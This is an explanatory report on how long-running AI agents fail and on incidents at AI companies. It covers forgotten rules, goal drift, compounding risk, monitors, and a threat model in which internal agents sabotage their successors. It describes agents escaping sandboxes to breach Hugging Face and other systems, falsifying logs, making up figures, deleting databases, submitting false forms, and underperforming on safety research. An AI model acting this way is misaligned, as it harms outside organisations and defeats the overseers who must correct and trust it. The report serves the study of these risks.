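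Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training and follow them without a reminder, but training doesn't teach them a particular company's rules, such as a $100 spending limit.

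The 30% is not an estimate for ordinary work, because Chen forced the summaries to be short and ended every test with a request to break the rule. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that many harnesses exclude from compaction. However, most of the tests used only one round of compaction, and in a further test violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. An agent that writes as fast as the Navier–Stokes agents would fill a million-token context window with its own output about seven times in 48 hours.

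In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the conditions under which losing a rule leads an agent to do damage. They ran 1,800 simulated jobs in 16 kinds of office and technical work, such as sorting a mailbox or releasing software. They varied whether the agent was under time pressure, whether its summary omitted the rules, and whether the environment offered a forbidden action that would work. The agent could always finish the job in a permitted way. Unauthorised actions were common only when the rules were missing and a forbidden action was available. Under those two conditions, agents took unauthorised actions in 55% of runs, and in 62% across ten further kinds of work. When the rules were put back, the rate fell to zero.

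Ying and colleagues call this "loss of control", a strong term for an agent that can no longer see the rule and is more like a new employee who was never told it than one who defies it. They removed the rules from the summaries on purpose, so their experiment shows what happens when a rule is missing. Chen's shows that ordinary summaries do drop rules. Both found that compaction did no harm as long as the summaries kept the rules.

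Chen fixed this by having the harness store the rules separately and reinsert them word for word after every compaction. This took only about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero and did not stop agents from doing permitted work. The fix does not cover rules that nobody has written down. The engineer in the data-loading example presumably expects the agent not to read her colleagues' private messages, but if she never said so, the harness cannot reinsert that rule.

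Agents can also become less likely to follow an instruction that is still in the context window. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models a list of things they must do and must not do, then carried on a long debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but between those turns it always included a required incident number. A supervisor who checked only for the incident number would not notice that the agent was breaking the ban.

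Gamage used formatting rules because a program can check them, but a model may well obey a ban on leaking passwords for longer than a ban on bullet points. Compliance hardly declined in one of the models, Gemma 4 31B, so the problem isn't inherent in long sessions. The finding is still a reason to measure prohibitions separately in any test of long runs, especially since most security rules are prohibitions.

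### Picking up a predecessor's mistakes

An agent can also gradually stop following its instructions even while it still has them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift and tested it in a simulated investment fund. The agent had one goal, such as maximising profit, while emails and news items in the simulation favoured another, such as cutting emissions, without telling it to change its goal. All four models drifted to some extent, although the best one kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. An agent writing at the Navier–Stokes pace produces 100,000 tokens in about 40 minutes.

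Newer models drift much less. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models from 2025 and found practically no drift over 30 simulated quarters. They then had the same models take over a fund from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model that had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and others recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of this test.

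Long runs contain many such handovers, from one context window to the next and from sub-agents to the main agent. If a company uses a cheaper model for the sub-agents, a stronger main agent may not correct their mistakes. The evidence comes from about ten simulated runs per setting, and when Menon and colleagues moved the test to a hospital emergency room, the effect depended heavily on the setting. It is still enough to show that a model taking over work can be affected by what the previous model did.

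Plain errors can spread in a similar way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and edited the record of earlier turns to vary the number of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect. Most current agents reason this way, so they probably copy arithmetic errors less than they copy a wrong goal.

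### One chance in 10,000, taken 5,000 times

Even an agent that never forgets or drifts takes more risks in a long run because it takes more actions. If each action has a probability p of being a serious misstep, the chance of at least one in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious misstep on each action, the chance of at least one is 0.2% in a run of 20 actions and 39% in a run of 5,000. At one action every 30 seconds, the short run takes ten minutes and the long one about 42 hours. Cutting the long run's risk to 1% would require an agent 50 times as reliable, making one serious misstep in 500,000 actions.

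Averages can hide how often long runs go wrong. An agent that acts safely 99.99% of the time still goes wrong in about two in five of its long runs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore recommends reporting the share of runs with any violation and the number of steps before the first one.

The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one misstep doesn't make another more or less likely. If p rises during the run, because the agent has lost a rule or keeps trying to get past the same barrier, 39% is too low. If p doubles after the first 1,000 actions, the risk is 59%. But missteps may also cluster in a few runs, in which case 39% is too high. For example, if a serious misstep is impossible in nine runs out of ten and has a 1 in 1,000 chance per action in the tenth, the average is still 1 in 10,000. Only about 10% of runs then contain a misstep, and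 those runs contain about five each.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found that a constant rate fitted METR's early data on long tasks well. Ord later concluded that the rate probably declines as a task goes on, which would mean that an agent that has got through the first day is less likely to fail on the second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that data of this kind can't show such a decline, because tasks differ in difficulty. Agents on hard tasks fail early, which leaves mostly agents on easy tasks, so the overall failure rate falls over time even if the rate within each task never changes. Only repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. All of this work measures failure to complete a task, so it doesn't cover harm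 that an agent may do while completing one.

Under the formula's assumptions, splitting the work into shorter runs leaves the chance of at least one serious misstep at 39%, because 250 runs of 20 actions add up to the same 5,000 actions. Shorter runs still help because a person can look at each result before the next run starts, the agent begins each run with its full instructions, and a mistake has less time to spread.

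### When no single step breaks the rule

In the credential case, OpenAI observed that each step could look acceptable by itself while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) had formalised this four months earlier. Its simplest example is an agent that reads a customer database and then emails someone outside the company. The agent may have permission for both actions, and either is harmless alone, but together they may leak data.

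They define a policy as a function that gives the probability that a proposed action would break a rule:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

A policy that limits what an agent may do can depend on four things: the agent's identity, everything it has done so far in the run, the action it proposes to take next, and a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have accessed. Ordinary permissions use only the agent's identity and the type of action. They can block an agent from sending any email, but they can't allow email until the agent opens the customer database and block it afterwards. Written instructions to the agent don't count as a policy here, because they make a violation less likely without preventing it. Human approval has a similar gap if the reviewer sees only the proposed email and not where its contents came from.

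The shared record matters when agents work together. At a bank, one agent may advise on a confidential takeover while another trades shares, and the law requires the bank to keep the two activities apart. If the first agent hands a job to the second, confidential information may pass between them even though each stays within its own permissions, and a record of either agent's actions alone would not show this.

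Kaptein and colleagues propose checking the path by keeping a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has opened, instead of rereading the path before every action. If levels run from 0 to 4 and the agent has opened a file at level 3, any attempt to send data outside would score 0.75, and the system could stop it or ask a person. This rule would produce more false alarms the longer an agent works. An agent that opened one confidential file on Monday would score 0.75 for every outside message until Wednesday, including those unrelated to the file.

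The argument that some violations exist only in the sequence of actions doesn't depend on the proposed system, which is untested. The paper reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such a product. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that writes and runs a program can pack many actions into what looks like a single step. They also acknowledge that their system assumes agents don't plan ways around it, which they considered reasonable for the agents of March 2026. The model that worked around OpenAI's scanner makes that assumption look doubtful.

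### The new safeguards and the replay test

OpenAI made four changes before it restored access. It turned the incidents into new tests that put the model in situations like those where it had misbehaved. It trained the model to retain instructions over long runs, and reports that the model then stayed within its limits for longer. It added an AI monitor that reads the whole record of a run as it develops and can pause the run and alert the user. Finally, it gave users an easier way to inspect a long run and see what the monitor had done.

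The monitor has to act at the right moment. *PASTABench* (2026), a collection of 1,139 recorded runs for testing such monitors, points out that checking single steps misses risks that build up, while judging a run after it finishes is too late to prevent anything. A monitor that pauses the agent early will interrupt much harmless work, and if it does so at two in the morning, the agent may get nothing more done that night. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor cautious on purpose and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

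After a pause, the user decides whether the run should continue. This decision has the same weakness as approval prompts, which testers in Anthropic's study usually clicked through even when the command was dangerous. A user who has seen ten false alarms may well dismiss the next one. But she has more to go on than those testers did, because the monitor can point her to a whole sequence of actions rather than one line of code.

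To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity, but it gives no numbers. It notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's choices vary and the reconstruction is imperfect. OpenAI already knew about these situations, so the test provides little evidence about how the safeguards would handle new kinds of failure.

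In one example of low severity, the model started a second agent session with fewer restrictions than it needed. In another, it looked through other machines under its user's account and tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. In a third, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it could stop on that machine, but the command timed out. The second and third might have been more serious if they had worked. OpenAI seems to have given weight to the damage done, which is reasonable for deciding what to repair but less so for predicting what the model will do next time.

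By 20 July, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is mildly reassuring, but the company relies partly on the monitor to find such cases, so it may not know about any the monitor missed.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the company for pausing the model and for publishing a candid account. He objects that a model which breaks out of restrictions to finish its task has a basic fault, and that catching its attempts is no solution in the medium or long term, because later models will get better at them. In his view, incidents are useful if they lead a company to the underlying fault, and dangerous if it merely patches each one.

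Besides patching, OpenAI retrained the model. But better memory for instructions helps only where the model had forgotten them, and in the credential case it deliberately evaded a check. Without rates of such behaviour from before and after the retraining, outsiders can't tell whether the tendency has weakened. In August, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning.

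## What has gone wrong so far, and how was it noticed?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

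The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, and both companies later found more incidents, some months old. Many of the known cases come from tests and training, often with the usual safeguards switched off. They are better evidence of what agents can do under those conditions than of how often everyday internal use goes wrong.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities, so it left out the safeguards it applies to the models its customers use. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

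Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal store of software packages, and the agents used it to leave each other messages and, through previously unknown flaws, to reach the internet. They then entered other organisations' systems.

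Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them, more than half, joined the attack. The 1,200 were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

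OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find the test's solutions online. METR concludes that the agents were more focused on finding out how the automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the flags, but expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, and OpenAI's account partly supports it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents expected, so the attack gained them nothing.

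According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also misused an account on another company's platform and an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

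### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package store. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator rights to it, and they took it offline and repaired it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

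Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Staff saw the behaviour, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. More human review would not have helped much if reviewers couldn't get a run stopped.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Dubach's account of Hugging Face's report, the agents entered the company's production systems on 11 July, and it cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal network led it to its agents. It connected them to the attack a day later, when both companies turned out to be investigating the same stolen credentials.

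OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July. It reported that it had shut down the research model and related models by 23 July, but it then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

OpenAI was not running its AI monitors on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is probably optimistic, because OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitor. Moreover, staff had received an alert in June and let the run continue.

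The agents also tried to falsify the record of their work. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the trajectories it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. Both findings can be true if OpenAI keeps separate records, and they give reviewers a reason to use records that agents can't alter.

### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

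Anthropic began checking its own cyber tests on 23 July and stopped all of them the same day. The check first found three incidents, across six of 141,006 runs (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The Claude models in these runs were supposed to attack practice targets. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The agents could therefore reach real systems without breaking out of the test environment.

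The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate runs. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library for the programming language Python. According to Android Authority, the package stayed there for about an hour, ran on 15 systems and exposed a security company's credentials. An internal research model scanned around 9,000 targets and broke into another organisation's system, but stopped after identifying the system as real.

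The earliest of these three incidents dated from April. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In August, staff collecting trajectories for METR found a set that the search had left out, and the fourth incident was in it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million trajectories, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending ten minutes on each would have needed about 770 working years. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe, which is some evidence that it works. The result is weaker evidence that the search would catch kinds of misbehaviour Anthropic hadn't thought to look for.

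### A police tip and 20 visa applications

By October the review had expanded to Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude and to tests that use real websites. The resulting report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes four kinds of less serious behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted forms it should not have, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed the limits of its own web tool.

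When a university's online tool returned an error during a scientific analysis, Claude Mythos Preview ran its calculations on the university's server without permission. Another model, which had not been released, couldn't open the practice copy of a government form, so it went to the real agency's website and submitted the form there. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) gives these examples.

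Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was told to fill in a form without submitting it. It clicked the last button, wrongly expecting a confirmation page, and submitted the form. The same model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up sighting in an unsolved murder case. Claude models also submitted 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

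Anthropic says all these cases had minimal real-world effect. The police tip did no harm because the police system marked it as spam, and the visa applications did none because they were incomplete and nobody processed them. But Anthropic's own safeguards had not stopped either of them. Anthropic told the police on 8 October, once it had confirmed the technical details.

The confirmation-page case looks like an ordinary mistake about how a website works. The university case is harder to excuse, because when the tool failed, the model used a server in a way its owner had not allowed. The report covers both tests and internal use, but the practice form was clearly part of a test. These cases do not show how often Claude does such things in Anthropic's daily work.

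### Government websites in Australia and the United States

In June, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, challenged the company to explain multiple breaches by its agents, including on Australian government sites, according to News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026). The article doesn't cover what the agents had been asked to do, what access they had or whether they saw patients' records, so readers can't judge the harm from it.

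Over the summer, OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while searching US federal websites for information. At the Department of Education, they found access keys meant for developers, though they collected only public data. They also took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that the AI evaluator Transluce saw agents that appeared to be OpenAI's try and fail to hack the Department of Education's site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

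By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Axios, cited by A News, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. Most of these had caused no known harm, and the total includes failed attempts and tests in which staff tried to make models misbehave, so it is not a count of break-ins.

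### The run of 20 September

On 20 September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time an AI monitor was running, and it flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, and the run stopped two and a half hours after that. News reports such as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* give the dates but not these times, so the times are harder to confirm than the July timeline.

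The monitor raised the alert quickly, and most of the delay came after a person had started looking. An agent that acts every 30 seconds takes 300 actions in two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Either this alert was classed as less severe or the rule wasn't yet working as intended. OpenAI says it contained the incident, and the news reports mention no damage to outside systems.

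### From minutes to months

OpenAI has also disclosed six smaller incidents and gave dates for two. In one of the dated incidents, an internal model looking for revenue figures tried access keys that other people had left exposed. One key worked but didn't yield the figures, so the model made them up and attributed them to the website it had been told to use. In the other, a model from the Astra family added unrelated instructions to its working summaries, including one for the next copy to ignore the developer's messages. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* (2026) gives the delay before each discovery.

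| Incident | Began | Noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | 20 September | 15 minutes |
| Agents in Hugging Face's production systems, noticed by Hugging Face | 11 July | by 13 July | up to 2 days |
| OpenAI model uses exposed keys | 15 May | 25 May | 10 days |
| The same agents' internet access, noticed by OpenAI | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
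| Astra-family model adds instructions to its summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 22 days |
| OpenAI agents in the Medicare portal | June | August | about 2 months |
| Anthropic's first three test incidents | from April | 23 July | up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth test incident | January | August | about 7 months |

Delays were shortest where somebody was monitoring the affected system at the time. In another such case, on 28 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers while testing an OpenAI model and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, according to OpenAI. Staff discovered Anthropic's four incidents, which had some of the longest delays, only when they went back through old records. The table can include only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, so the real delays may well be longer.

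### Deleted databases at ordinary companies

The best-known failures at ordinary companies are simpler and more visible. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, said the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing a routine job in a test environment. When it ran into a credentials problem, it used a token from an unrelated file. The token had far wider permissions than its purpose required, and the deletion took nine seconds. The hosting company later recovered the data.

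In a similar case in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

Both agents were doing everyday work, not being tested on hacking. Neither had to escape a sandbox, because its permissions already allowed the deletion. People tend to notice soon when a production database is missing, so no monitor was needed to detect the deletions, but by then only a good backup could help. If an agent had quietly copied the same database instead, it might have gone unnoticed for months.

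### Poor access control or misalignment?

One view is that these are failures of access control, the limits on who can reach which system. A token with narrower permissions would have protected PocketOS's database, and a correct network setting would have kept Claude's attacks inside the simulation. The Next Web takes this view of Anthropic's test incidents because the models had not decided to break out and had been told that nothing around them was real. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it mapped out what it could do.

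The other view is that the incidents show misalignment, because the agents pursued something their developers didn't want. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and then carried on. Other agents found the same message board, called the activity unethical and refused to join. All of them were in the same kind of sandbox, so access alone can't explain why some attacked and others didn't.

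The companies accept parts of both views. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic blamed its test incidents on a failure of operational security and on two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI traced part of its models' behaviour to training, which had sometimes rewarded them for cheating and probing their surroundings.

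How a company sets up a model also affects how likely it is to attack other systems. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises other systems during ExploitGym. With the harness and standing instructions that its customers' models have, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold, which suggests that the July agents were far more dangerous than the same models would be in ordinary use. But a hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers would still leave seven, and any agent that finds a way out can share it with the others.

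Better access control would probably have prevented the harm in every case where the cause is known, so it is the more urgent repair. But it is hard to close every gap. When OpenAI rebuilt its defences in September and set teams of agents to attack them, the agents found new flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws and says it found no route that agents could easily use while evading its monitors. Other gaps may remain, so the company still depends on its agents not trying to find them.

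One of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. That is a judgment about future models, and the damage so far doesn't show whether it is right.

### The pauses and how they ended

OpenAI halted some of its training twice. After the July attack, it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It stopped training its most capable models after the incident of 20 September. It announced this second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing its agents' behaviour on US government sites.

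The second pause lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't make this public until 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 11 days is about a tenth of that, so the pause itself can't have slowed the company much.

OpenAI changed its training conditions more than its training timetable. Its most advanced models now train without live internet access and practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. This removes the kind of access that agents misused on government websites, but models can't learn from stored copies how a real site responds.

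Anthropic resumed cyber testing after the July halt with a new safeguard. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In October the company decided to cut internet access for all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked. It is unclear whether it had confirmed this by December.

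In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI has since published system cards (safety reports) for a later version, GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says these cover tests of whether agents get around restrictions, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. The company seems to have replaced the shelved model instead of stopping releases.

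## Why is access inside an AI company a special risk?

When an agent deletes a customer database, a good backup can undo the damage. An agent at an AI company can also damage the next AI model, because it helps build that model. Apollo Research has published two studies of this danger, by Stix and colleagues in April 2025 and by Pistillo and colleagues in November 2026.

Pistillo and colleagues point out that a company uses its newest model internally before customers get it. The model works on the company's own research, writing training code, preparing data and running tests for its successor. Companies can't yet guarantee that a model pursues the goals they intend, so one of these agents may be misaligned without anyone knowing. It could then alter the successor's training to give it the same unwanted goals, or interfere with the tests so that staff approve a misaligned successor. The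 successor is more capable and takes over the same work, so the process can repeat. They call this a "misalignment cycle" and label their diagram of it "illustrative".

The first half of the argument describes what companies already do, but the second depends on experiments and conjecture about what a misaligned model would do with its access.

### Models that customers never see

In 2025 there was little public evidence of AI companies using models internally before release. Stix and colleagues found that OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it and had finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, more than a year before the public heard of it. A clearer example came in August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed an internal model, known only as Model 2, that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon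 filters off*. The model was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5.

During this period, customers and most outside testers can't report faults, so the company has to find them itself, often by using the model for real work. But a delay can also help safety. Stix and colleagues commend OpenAI for using the early Voice Engine to study its risks.

They also expect that companies may one day keep their best models to themselves permanently. A model that could replace AI researchers, a company's scarcest staff, might be worth more used inside the company than sold, and competitors can't learn from a model they can't use. This part is a forecast, and companies have continued to release strong models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

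### How far handoff has gone

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of all AI research and development to internal agents, including decisions about safety and release. Handoff is complete once agents develop their own successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorisation. Its three parts are executing the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

They consider the handoff of execution nearly complete. Agents write most of the code, generate and filter training data, and supply the reward signal, the score that a model learns to maximise in training. However, the evidence doesn't show that the handoff is nearly complete. Much of Anthropic's research is only at the level "AI collaborates", where people still make the decisions between steps, and OpenAI's agents still fail at most of its longer research tasks.

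Pistillo and colleagues calculate that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches a human safety reviewer. Going by OpenAI's figures, 0.001 to 0.01% of its coding trajectories went to review. At Anthropic, the 50 or so transcripts that people read each week are at most 0.0001% of the estimated total. These percentages cover only the search for harmful behaviour, so if the engineer in the data-loading example reads her agent's code and sends it back, her check doesn't count. The study's summary nevertheless says that people "review less than 0.01% of internal AI agent activity", which readers could easily take to include such checks.

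Decision-making is the part that agents have taken over least. People still do most of the work of setting research direction, such as choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. They also keep control over steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or a release. But agents have started to make the lower-level choices. In Anthropic's weak-supervisor project, agents designed every experiment and people set only the overall direction.

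Pistillo and colleagues regard handing over decisions as a much bigger step than the other two. An agent with authority over research could approve safety experiments that waste computing time, or favour model designs that are harder to monitor. A reviewer may mistake such decisions for ordinary poor choices, which human researchers make too, whereas a hidden way into a program is something that shouldn't be there at all.

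### Cheating and scheming

Stix and colleagues describe two ways a model can become misaligned. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, or a model may behave well in training for reasons that don't carry over to new situations. The first has happened at OpenAI, where training sometimes rewarded cheating.

The misalignment cycle, as Apollo describes it, depends mainly on scheming, which Stix and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. An agent that only cheats to finish a task has no obvious reason to care what the next model is like. Stix and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect scheming, called instrumental convergence. An agent is usually more likely to reach its final goal, whatever that is, if it has more computing power and nobody shuts it down or changes its instructions. An agent with a long enough task might therefore seek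 resources and avoid oversight even if its goal sounds harmless.

In one hypothetical example of this risk, a company tells an agent to improve AI research. The agent does well and gets more computing power and freedom. Ethics reviews and arguments among staff slow it down, so it finds ways around them, and its training rewards the faster results. Eventually it seeks power for its own sake. For this to happen, several things would have to go wrong in a row. In particular, the company's training would have to keep rewarding the evasion without anyone noticing.

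Experiments have produced parts of this behaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran models as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations, where some covertly changed code and some mislabelled transcripts to affect what happened later. The mislabelling matters because developers can use labelled transcripts to train and test other models. These case studies used invented scenarios, so they show that models can act this way but not how often they do so in real work.

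There is also experimental evidence that a company might not notice a misaligned model. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to tell ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". Models are also getting better at recognising a test and behaving differently in it. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence that a model is aligned, though these findings don't make it more likely that the production models are misaligned.

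In November, OpenAI reported what may be the most relevant case from real use, which it labelled covert underperformance on safety research tasks. Pistillo and colleagues cite the case as an example of the threat from agents that do AI research, but they don't say whether it affected a later model.

Some of Apollo's argument applies even to agents that aren't scheming. Suppose an agent is testing a new model for dangerous behaviour, the test program keeps crashing, and the agent makes up the results just to finish the task. The company then has false evidence about its next model. Agents have already made up figures in other work, so this danger is much less speculative than the danger of a model deliberately shaping its successor.

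### Passing a flaw to the next model

Pistillo and colleagues list several ways an agent could influence a successor. It could tamper with the text the successor learns from, or with the reward models, which are separate models that score the successor's answers during training. It could also slow down alignment research, so that staff have worse tools when the successor arrives.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes eight pathways to catastrophe. Four concern safety research or future models: broad underperformance in safety research, targeted sabotage of that research, hidden weaknesses in code that would help later misaligned models, and poisoned training data. A fifth is a lasting rogue deployment inside the company.

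Many internal agents have enough access for at least some of this. But neither of Apollo's studies documents an agent deliberately passing its own goals to a later model. To succeed, an agent would have to make a change that survives all the other data and training and still has the intended effect on a model that doesn't exist yet. Human researchers often fail to get the behaviour they want from training even when they work openly.

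The word "cycle" also implies that the flaw survives many times. If it survives n new models, each with probability s, the chance that it is still there at the end is

s^n

A flaw with a 50% chance of surviving each model's training and checks lasts through five models only 3% of the time. With a 90% chance, it lasts 59% of the time. So a cycle requires a flaw that nearly always survives. Pistillo and colleagues fear that the chance of survival will rise as agents take over the checks, because a misaligned model could then help its successor pass them. The most useful defence is therefore a check on each new model that the previous model had no part in. This won't prevent new flaws, but it makes old ones less likely to persist.

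Faster research leaves less time for such checks. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that AI algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that after a year the same result takes a third of the computing power in training. They suppose that AI help raises this to ninefold a year. The time t that it then takes to make one old year's progress follows from

9^t = 3

which gives t = 0.5, or six months. They call this a tripling of the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed, since two threefold improvements now fit into one year. A true tripling would mean a 27-fold improvement each year and would shorten the old year to four months. In 2025 the doubling was an invented example. METR's estimate of November 2026 for Anthropic is also about a doubling, although it measures models' scores and not the efficiency of algorithms.

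People could misuse the same access. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive who shares unrestricted use of the next model with a few trusted researchers and gradually comes to use it for personal ends. They also mention an employee who alters training data so that every later model stays loyal to him. An agent that obeys its user perfectly would make both schemes easier, so some fixes for misalignment would not help prevent them.

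### METR's assessment of four companies

In February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. It wanted to know whether these models could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

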